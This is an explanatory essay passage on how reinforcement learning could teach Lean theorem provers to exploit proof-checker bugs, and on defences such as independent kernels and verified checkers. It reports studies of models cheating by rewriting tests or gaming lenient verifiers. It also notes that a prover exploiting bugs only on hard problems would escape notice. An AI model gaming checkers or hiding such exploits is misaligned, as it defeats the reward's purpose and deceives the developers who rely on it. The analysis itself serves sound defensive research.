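A prover that writes nearly all of a working exploit gets the same reward as one that writes nonsense, because the kernel rejects both. Until an attempt gets past the kernel, training has nothing to reinforce. Early in training, whether a model learns to exploit the kernel therefore depends heavily on how often it produces a complete exploit by chance.

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being an exploit, independently of the others. All N attempts miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one exploit is

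1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a probability p = 10⁻⁸ of producing an exploit, the chance of at least one in a billion attempts is 99.995 per cent, and the expected number is about ten. For p = 10⁻¹², the chance is 0.1 per cent. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 8,192 proofs in each round of reinforcement learning, so a billion attempts would take about 122,000 rounds.

Nobody seems to have measured p for a kernel exploit, and it wouldn't stay constant. Training on ordinary proofs could lower p by making strange files rarer, and knowledge of the kernel's source code could raise it by many orders of magnitude.

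### One success among eight attempts

DeepSeek trained its prover with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models on answers that a program can check. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The result is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

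A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight proofs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one proof passes, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The successful proof's advantage is then (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. (*NGRPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, gives 2.47, which matches a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

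| Accepted proofs out of eight | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The method pushes the model harder towards rarer successes. In a group of 32, the size DeepSeek used, a single accepted proof has an advantage of about 5.6. The formula doesn't depend on why the checker accepted the proof, so if that proof exploits a bug in the checker, it gets the same push as it would for real mathematical insight.

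A single update may not achieve much, though. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that when successes are this rare, the update rests on one or two attempts that happened to succeed, so the signal is noisy. An exploit with a rate of 10⁻⁵ would turn up in about one of every twelve DeepSeek rounds, and in only one of that round's 256 groups. The model might drift away from the exploit before it turned up again.

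Groups with no successes are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a training run with 16 attempts per question in which every attempt was wrong in nearly 45 per cent of groups early on and about 35 per cent at the end. Many teams skip updates on such groups. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, draws up to twelve times as many questions as it needs and keeps only groups with mixed results. In a prover's training, such a filter would discard an impossible theorem almost every time but keep the one group in which an exploit had "proved" it.

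### What the model already does

An exploit has to appear in the model's own attempts before GRPO can make it more common. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They could edit both the problem file and the test file, so they could earn the reward by changing the target or making the test always pass.

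Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others then trained on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before another round of reinforcement learning. As is common practice, this data included every solution that passed the test, so it also included some that cheated, about 1.2 per cent of the total. Several of the models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one came to cheat on over 96 per cent of problems. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, so a few examples of cheating don't always teach a model to cheat.

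Expert iteration, the other method DeepSeek used, also trains the next model on whatever the checker accepted. An exploit that enters the data this way is equivalent to the cheating solutions from o4-mini.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found much less amplification in a more ordinary setting. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight. One version based the reward on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other used about a hundred extra tests per task. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed roughly the same throughout the 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already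 making and did not teach it to look for gaps in the tests.

### Hard and false statements

Honest proofs compete with exploits for reward, and on easy problems they win by sheer numbers. Suppose a prover writes an exploit once in 100,000 attempts on every problem. If it also proves the theorem honestly at a rate h, the share of exploits among its accepted proofs is

10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + h)

These rates are invented for illustration:

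| Honest success rate | Share of exploits among accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% (10⁻⁵) | 50% |
| 0 (the statement is unprovable) | 100% |

The exploit is equally rare in every row. But on a false statement, only the exploit earns a reward, so every update from that statement teaches the model to use it.

How teams choose problems can make this better or worse. Ren and colleagues restricted DeepSeek's reinforcement learning to problems that the model could already solve sometimes. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a training set of statements that its own model proved in between an eighth and a half of attempts. A false statement would almost never get through such a filter while the exploit was rare. Expert iteration lacks this protection because it keeps returning to problems that earlier versions of the model failed to solve.

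Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false. In the first pass, it proves the 800 true ones, and the team keeps one proof of each. The 200,000 attempts at the false ones produce about two exploits. In each later pass, the prover attempts only the remaining false statements and produces about two more. After five passes, the training data contains 800 genuine proofs and about ten exploits, so exploits make up about 1.2 per cent. The data of Khalifa and colleagues happened to have the same share of cheating solutions, although their models and task were very different.

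The 20 per cent in this example is realistic, at least for one older dataset. To build its first prover, DeepSeek had a model translate competition problems from English into Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that at least 20 per cent of the statements were wrong even after filtering. If that share applies to the whole filtered set of 712,073, more than 140,000 statements were wrong. Ren and colleagues say that expert iteration for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 largely followed the same procedure, with more machine-translated problems, but they don't say how many of those were false.

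Other collections have the same problem. *FormalMATH* (2025) reports that 1.6 per cent of its benchmark's statements were discarded because a prover proved the opposite. This is a minimum, since a weak prover can't refute every false statement. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a problem from the Numina collection that asks for four primes, each 2, 3, 5 or 7, that add up to 190, although four such primes can't add up to more than 28. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and confirmed 398 faults, such as false theorems, contradictory assumptions and unsound axioms.

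Contradictory assumptions are a different problem, because a prover can exploit them with a valid proof. One statement in DeepSeek's data assumed that the square of every complex number is −1, so any conclusion could be proved from it. To find and remove such statements, Xin and colleagues ran their prover to try to derive `False` from the assumptions.

They also searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time, which saves computing time when the statement is false. If Lean ever accepted both proofs, the checker would be faulty. But the search stopped as soon as it found either proof, so it would have missed this warning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the rewards and answers recorded during training can't, in general, reveal which accepted answers are wrong. The proof allows any accepted answer to be right or wrong. But in mathematics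 a statement and its negation can't both be true, and a team could use this to test its checker.

A model that faces a false statement doesn't always cheat. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped build a Lean library and came across three false statements. It kept leaving them unproved and suggesting larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. But nobody was training that agent on accepted proofs at the time.

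Harder problems seem to encourage shortcuts even when an honest solution exists. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. The checking program tested only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains passed. The models produced 40 such shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. The researchers also trained two copies of one model. The first was rewarded for passing the same weak check, and it took more and more shortcuts from about the middle of training. The second had to give answers that still worked after the trains were renamed, and it took almost none.

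### Making the reward denser

Developers have good reason to give provers more feedback than a single yes or no. If a proof needs five steps and the model gets each right once in 100 attempts, it completes the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If it can work on each step separately, it needs about 500. The same arithmetic would apply to an exploit with five unusual features if the feedback showed which ones the model had got right.

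Subgoals mostly don't reward progress towards an exploit. DeepSeek split hard theorems into smaller lemmas and rewarded proofs of those, which gives credit for progress towards the theorem. An exploit like the one behind the Collatz disproof needs a strange data type that no sensible lemma would mention. However, if a model's plan for a proof is mistaken, one of its lemmas may be false, and the prover will try to prove it anyway.

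**Partial credit** is a newer kind of reward. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) give one score to each tactic before a failed proof's first error and a different score to each tactic from that error onward. This raised one prover's result on the miniF2F benchmark from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent with 64 attempts per problem, but made no real difference on another benchmark, ProofNet. The scores come from the elaborator, so they could help a model learn to write metaprograms that run without errors, but not to find a malformed term that the kernel fails to reject. Partial credit also relies on Lean reporting every error, which it failed to do with `apply?`.

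Some methods can train even on groups in which every attempt failed. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary perfect attempt to every group, so when all eight real attempts fail, each gets a negative advantage. This encourages the model to try something new when a theorem is hard but provable, but it also pushes the model away from every honest approach when the theorem is false.

**Error messages** are more useful than a yes-or-no reward for building an exploit. A prover that can run Lean during an attempt, as Leanabell-Prover-V2 does, can use them to find out why its file failed and change it. When the kernel rejects a term, the message usually identifies the rule the term broke. A model could therefore get the features of an exploit right one at a time, and the final yes-or-no reward would only have to confirm the result. This works best for a model already trying to get past the kernel, since the messages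 are just as helpful for repairing an honest proof.

**Curricula**, which start with easy tasks and move on to harder ones, could also help a prover learn to find exploits. Developers might create such a curriculum by accident if they start with a weak reward script and repair each hole after the prover finds it, which gives the prover gradually harder targets. Similarly, KernelBench's maintainers saw new, less obvious exploits appear after they had patched the old ones. Nobody has reported a prover that progressed from exploiting faults in a script to exploiting faults in the proof checker's kernel.

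**Skills from other tasks** may matter most, because a model can bring them to its first attempt at a proof. The models that had learned to cheat in the number game also cheated on ordinary programming problems, for example by copying expected answers from the visible tests. Skill at finding security holes in software could also carry over. A model trained to find them may have a far larger p than an older prover, even if neither has ever been rewarded for fooling Lean.

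Every additional source of feedback is another program that can contain faults. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. After a few steps, the model learned nothing more from rewards based only on the final outcome, which is the usual argument for denser feedback. But the model exploited the checkers that were too lenient, and its true score suffered.

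### One proof for every problem

Most exploits in games work in only one game. Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners, for example, earns points only there. But a proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem, so the prover doesn't have to find a proof that suits each one, as it would if it were proving them genuinely. It can paste the same text into every file and change only the last line.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied how this affects training, using a tiny neural network with about 100,000 adjustable numbers that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's overall error rate.

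Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. With GRPO and groups of eight, that share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, but rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one. Training on any problem updates the same network, so accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared.

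This could explain why Zhang and Khalifa's team got such different results. A wrong program that passes three weak tests works on only one task, while a rewritten test file passes on all of them. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it in those experiments. Their network was very small, they planted the wrong answers themselves, and the shared answer barely gained with some training settings.

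A learned checker gives a more realistic example. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged answers to mathematics questions. After about 450 rounds, the model being trained had found that the judge would accept a single character, such as an opening bracket, or a long stretch of gibberish, neither of which was related to any particular question. A gap remained between the measured reward and the true one, and training eventually collapsed.

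DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is contrary evidence, because the model seldom used the `apply?` fault, which could also have "proved" almost any theorem. Even an exploit that works everywhere has to occur often enough for training to reinforce it.

### The same verdict every time

A proof of `False` also works reliably, because a kernel normally returns the same result each time it checks the same file. By contrast, the network that exploited Q\*bert's blinking cubes did so in only eight of 30 games.

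Reliability matters even on problems that the prover can solve honestly. Take a large group in which 30 per cent of the proofs pass. Each accepted proof has an advantage of about 1.53, and each rejected one about −0.65. Honest attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time, so their ups and downs cancel:

0.3 × 1.53 − 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0

An exploit that always works averages 1.53. Training will therefore shift the model from honest proofs to the exploit, even though a single accepted proof of either kind earns the same reward. An exploit that worked only eight times in 30 would average about −0.07, and training would slowly discourage it.

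Some kernel exploits are less dependable. The one that overflowed Lean's reference counter needed a machine with plenty of free memory, and an update to Lean can disable any such exploit.

An exploit that worked every time on every problem would also be easy to notice if the prover always used it, because the prover would suddenly solve the whole training set, including false statements. In a procedure like the one Xin and colleagues used, it would derive `False` from the assumptions of every statement, and the filter would discard them all. Once every proof in every group passed, all advantages would be zero and learning would stop. A prover that used the exploit only when a problem was too hard would raise much less suspicion, because its score would climb gradually, as developers hope.

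## Independent checkers and checkers proved correct

Proof checking has two defences that the exploited simulators lacked. Users can run several kernels on the same exported proof and trust the proof only if all of them accept it. Developers can also prove mathematically that a kernel follows its own rules.

### Why kernels should agree

The rules of Lean's logic determine exactly which proof terms are valid. Two programmers can independently write kernels in different languages, and if neither makes a mistake, both kernels will reject every term that breaks a rule. If one kernel accepts a file and the other rejects it, the disagreement is worth investigating.

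Sometimes the reason is harmless, such as a kernel running out of time or failing to find an equality that the rules allow. The Lean Kernel Arena includes 30 such corner cases and accepts either verdict on them.

Two physics engines that used different ordinary methods to approximate the same law would disagree constantly, even if neither had a bug. For the weight on a spring from earlier, with a frequency of 1 and a time step of 0.01 seconds, explicit Euler gives 10 per cent too much energy after ten seconds. A slightly different method, which updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the position, keeps the energy within about 1 per cent.

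Collisions make the differences worse. If the gap between two simulations doubles every tenth of a second, a difference of a nanometre grows to about a metre in three seconds. Anyone comparing two engines therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and an optimizer can exploit errors within that tolerance. A second engine would probably still have exposed Sims's most extreme swimmers, but it couldn't settle a borderline case.

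Leonardo de Moura's case for running several kernels depends on the kernels being exact. Slides from Lean (2026) state, "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone." According to the extracts skybrian posted from the postmortem on the Collatz bug, the method still works, because the file had to exploit two different bugs in two implementations.

### Thirty-six kernels on one test site

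The Arena has given kernel developers a common set of tests since January 2026. On the day it launched, Chris Bailey reported that he had added to nanoda a missing check that a theorem's statement is a proposition. He was also working on a stricter rule about duplicate names, a problem Hanson had raised.

By 28 November, the Arena was testing 36 checkers, written in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Each had to judge 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject. Twenty-seven checkers accepted no invalid proofs, although several of these declined some tests. The other nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total. One of the nine, metalean-fast, still accepted the file derived from the Collatz disproof.

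Running a second kernel needn't take much processor time. Checking Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, took the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16, and the fastest checker just over one. Reservoir now includes instructions for adding other kernels to comparator, which an older edition of Lean's manual describes as using only the official one.

### When two checkers fail together

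Suppose each of two kernels accepts one in 1,000 of the bad proofs in some collection. If their failures are independent, the chances multiply, and both accept only one bad proof in a million.

Shared faults spoil this calculation. Let p be each kernel's chance of failing, and suppose that a share s of its failures come from causes that affect both kernels. The chance that both fail is then approximately

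sp + ((1 − s)p)²

With p = 1/1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Bad proofs that pass both kernels, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Even if only 1 per cent of faults are shared, joint failures are 11 times as common. A third kernel with the same shared faults wouldn't make them much rarer.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and all 27 were right on more than 99 per cent of the tests.

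On 1,255 tests, however, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, only about 126 such tests would have been expected. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is 54 times better than relying on one program, but much worse than the 0.4 expected if the programs failed independently. The common share was therefore about 2 per cent.

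The Arena's results show a similar pattern. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which involves a nested data type. If the 29 mistakes had fallen randomly across the 97 invalid proofs, the chance of six or more landing on the same proof would have been less than one in 10,000. Five of the 97 tests mention nesting in their names, and they account for 16 of the 29 mistakes. The official kernel's developers also had trouble with nesting. These results don't give a fair estimate of how often kernels fail, because many of the tests come from faults somebody had already found.

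Some of the six are also related. Both mistakes made by nanoclo, a Rust checker, recur in nanoclo-fortran, and all four made by metalean-slow recur in metalean-fast. Judging by their names, the six acceptances come from four designs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes nanoda as an independent checker with a different approach, and its *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda. Agreement between nanoda and sonanoda therefore adds less assurance than agreement between nanoda and the official kernel.

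lean4lean, which inherited the Collatz bug along with the official kernel's code for inductive types, shows what copying can do. The Arena warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, explains that his program and the C++ kernel even share the data structure that represents proof terms.

Separately written kernels can also share a source of error outside their own code. They all read the same exported file, so an exporter that wrote out the wrong theorem would make all of them check the wrong one.

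Multiplying the chances makes sense for a prover that triggers faults by accident. If one file in a million triggers a fault in Lean's kernel and one in a million triggers an unrelated fault in nanoda, about one in a trillion triggers both. For someone who looks for faults deliberately, the effort for each kernel simply adds up, so if finding a fault takes a week for each, finding one in both takes two weeks.

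A file with a separate trick for each of the two kernels would fail, because each kernel would reject the trick meant for the other. The Collatz file instead used a single expression that both kernels accepted.

### Proving a checker correct

Carneiro argues that testing is better at catching frequent, minor bugs than soundness bugs, which are rare and usually occur in situations the developer never considered. A correctness proof covers every input, including those.

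The proof has to show that whenever the program accepts a term, the term obeys the rules of the logic. This would rule out implementation bugs in the code the proof covers. Whether the rules lead to a contradiction is a separate question. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so every such project has to assume something.

Candle has the most complete proof of the three main projects. It is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic than Lean's and a kernel of about 500 lines. In *Candle* (2022), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues prove that every theorem the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. They combine proofs that the logic's rules preserve truth, that the kernel's functions follow those rules, and that the compiler preserves the kernel's behaviour when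 translating it into machine code.

The result also covers code that a user runs inside Candle. Even a malicious metaprogram can't create a theorem without going through the kernel's rules. In 2023, Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel and extended the proof to cover it. Developers can therefore add to a verified kernel and keep its guarantee, as long as they extend the proof as well.

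Candle's users still have to trust several things, including HOL4, another proof assistant that the team used to prove its results, and the assumption that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what remains trusted in checkers built with the same verified compiler. The list includes the formal definitions of the logic and the input parsers, the mathematical model of the processor and its surroundings, and HOL4 along with the computer it runs on. A mistake in the definition of the logic would be especially awkward, because the proof would then be about the wrong logic.

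MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, deals with Rocq's more complicated logic. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2025) present a type checker and prove that it accepts exactly the terms their formal rules allow. They assume that computation in Rocq's logic always terminates, which they can't prove inside Rocq. Carneiro credits the project with finding a bug in Rocq during work on a theorem about removing unused variables.

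The proof omits Rocq's module system and a few other features, and it takes the guard checker as given. Of the three recent Rocq faults described earlier, two were in the guard checker and one was in restoring a safety setting at the end of a module, so the proof covers none of them. Rocq's users still rely mainly on its ordinary, unverified kernel.

lean4lean is at an earlier stage. Carneiro has defined Lean's typing rules formally, proved some basic properties of them, and verified some representative functions of his checker. The work has already exposed a soundness bug, which is now fixed. Because his code closely mirrors the official kernel's, he hopes that verifying it will also provide strong evidence about the C++ version. The similarity that makes lean4lean a poor second opinion is an advantage here.

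Carneiro still needs to prove some form of unique typing, which says that any two types of the same term are equal under Lean's rules. His earlier proof contained a mistake. He arranged the typing rules in numbered stages and assumed that substituting a stage-j term into a stage-i term gives a result at stage max(i, j). The result is only guaranteed to be at stage i + j, so the induction fails. He still believes unique typing is true, and he has another route to proving Lean's logic consistent that doesn't rely on it.

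He also says inductive types are the largest gap in the theory. His checker handles them in practice, but he hasn't settled exactly what a valid inductive definition adds to the rules. The Collatz bug was in that area, so his existing proofs couldn't have ruled it out. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) confirms that nobody has yet formalized a proof that Lean's logic is sound.

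### What random testing found in a verified compiler

The best evidence that such proofs remove bugs in practice comes from compilers. Most compilers rely on testing, but CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

Csmith generates random but valid C programs. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers or settings, ran the compiled versions, and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. As with comparing two kernels, this works because the rules determine the correct result, in this case what a C program should output.

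Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. This included CompCert at first, but its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which had not been proved correct at the time. The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in its verified optimization passes.

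By early 2011, CompCert's developers had repaired the front end, and Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs in the development version after about six years of processor time. If bugs had turned up at an average rate of one every two years of processor time, the chance of finding none in six would have been only 5 per cent. This result is evidence only about bugs that Csmith's programs could reveal, and Csmith didn't steer its search towards bugs as an optimizer would.

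The study also found a mistake in what CompCert's proof assumed. The formal model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number in one kind of instruction, so CompCert could generate a number too large to fit in the real instruction. The assembler, which turns the instructions into machine code, rejected it. A correct proof can still fail to apply to the real machine if it relies on an incorrect model of the hardware.

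In three weeks of later testing, Zhang, Sun and Su found 29 bugs that crashed CompCert (*Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing*, 2017). A compiler that crashes doesn't produce wrong code, just as a kernel that crashes doesn't certify a false theorem. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé point out that wrong code could still come from the models of the source and target languages, and from the ways the verified compiler calls unverified code.

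### How much belongs in the kernel

A kernel that does less also gives an optimizer fewer places to look for bugs. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's creator, made roughly this argument on his blog Machine Logic in July 2026, in response to the Collatz disproof. He asked why systems like Lean put so much into the kernel when other systems build the same features from simpler ones outside it. He also acknowledged that someone might find a "new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle the next day.

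Recursive functions show the difference. Suppose a user wants a function with f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = 2f(n). A kernel could check that the definition is safe and add the two equations to what it accepts. Alternatively, a program outside the kernel can proceed as follows:

1. Define the smallest set of pairs that contains (0, 1) and that also contains (n + 1, 2m) whenever it contains (n, m).
2. Prove that each whole number n appears in exactly one pair.
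3. Define f(n) as the other member of that pair, and derive the two equations as theorems.

Suppose someone tries to define g(n) = g(n) + 1, which would imply 0 = 1. The smallest set that contains (n, m + 1) whenever it contains (n, m) is empty, so step 2 fails, and the kernel needs no built-in rules for recursion. This approach means more work for whoever writes that program, and often longer proofs.

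Lean's history gives Paulson's argument some support. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in any of its releases. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections to the kernel, largely to improve performance. Later exploits involved all three. Hanson's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used a malformed number, and the Collatz file combined a nested type with a projection. But Lean 3 also had fewer users and no capable language models searching it for bugs, so its lack of reported bugs may partly reflect less scrutiny.

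Lean's developers have responded to the bug by adding checks and planning more checkers instead of shrinking the kernel. In the note on version 4.32.2, they promise to invest in hardening, testing and independent implementations. Three of the twelve kernel changes listed for version 4.33.0 concern nested types, which the kernel still processes itself.

Another practical reason to keep Lean's design is that Lean stores proof terms, so nanoda can re-check them. Anyone who wants to check an Isabelle proof independently first has to make Isabelle record it. A smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs, and other kernels may catch the remaining ones by re-checking stored proofs.
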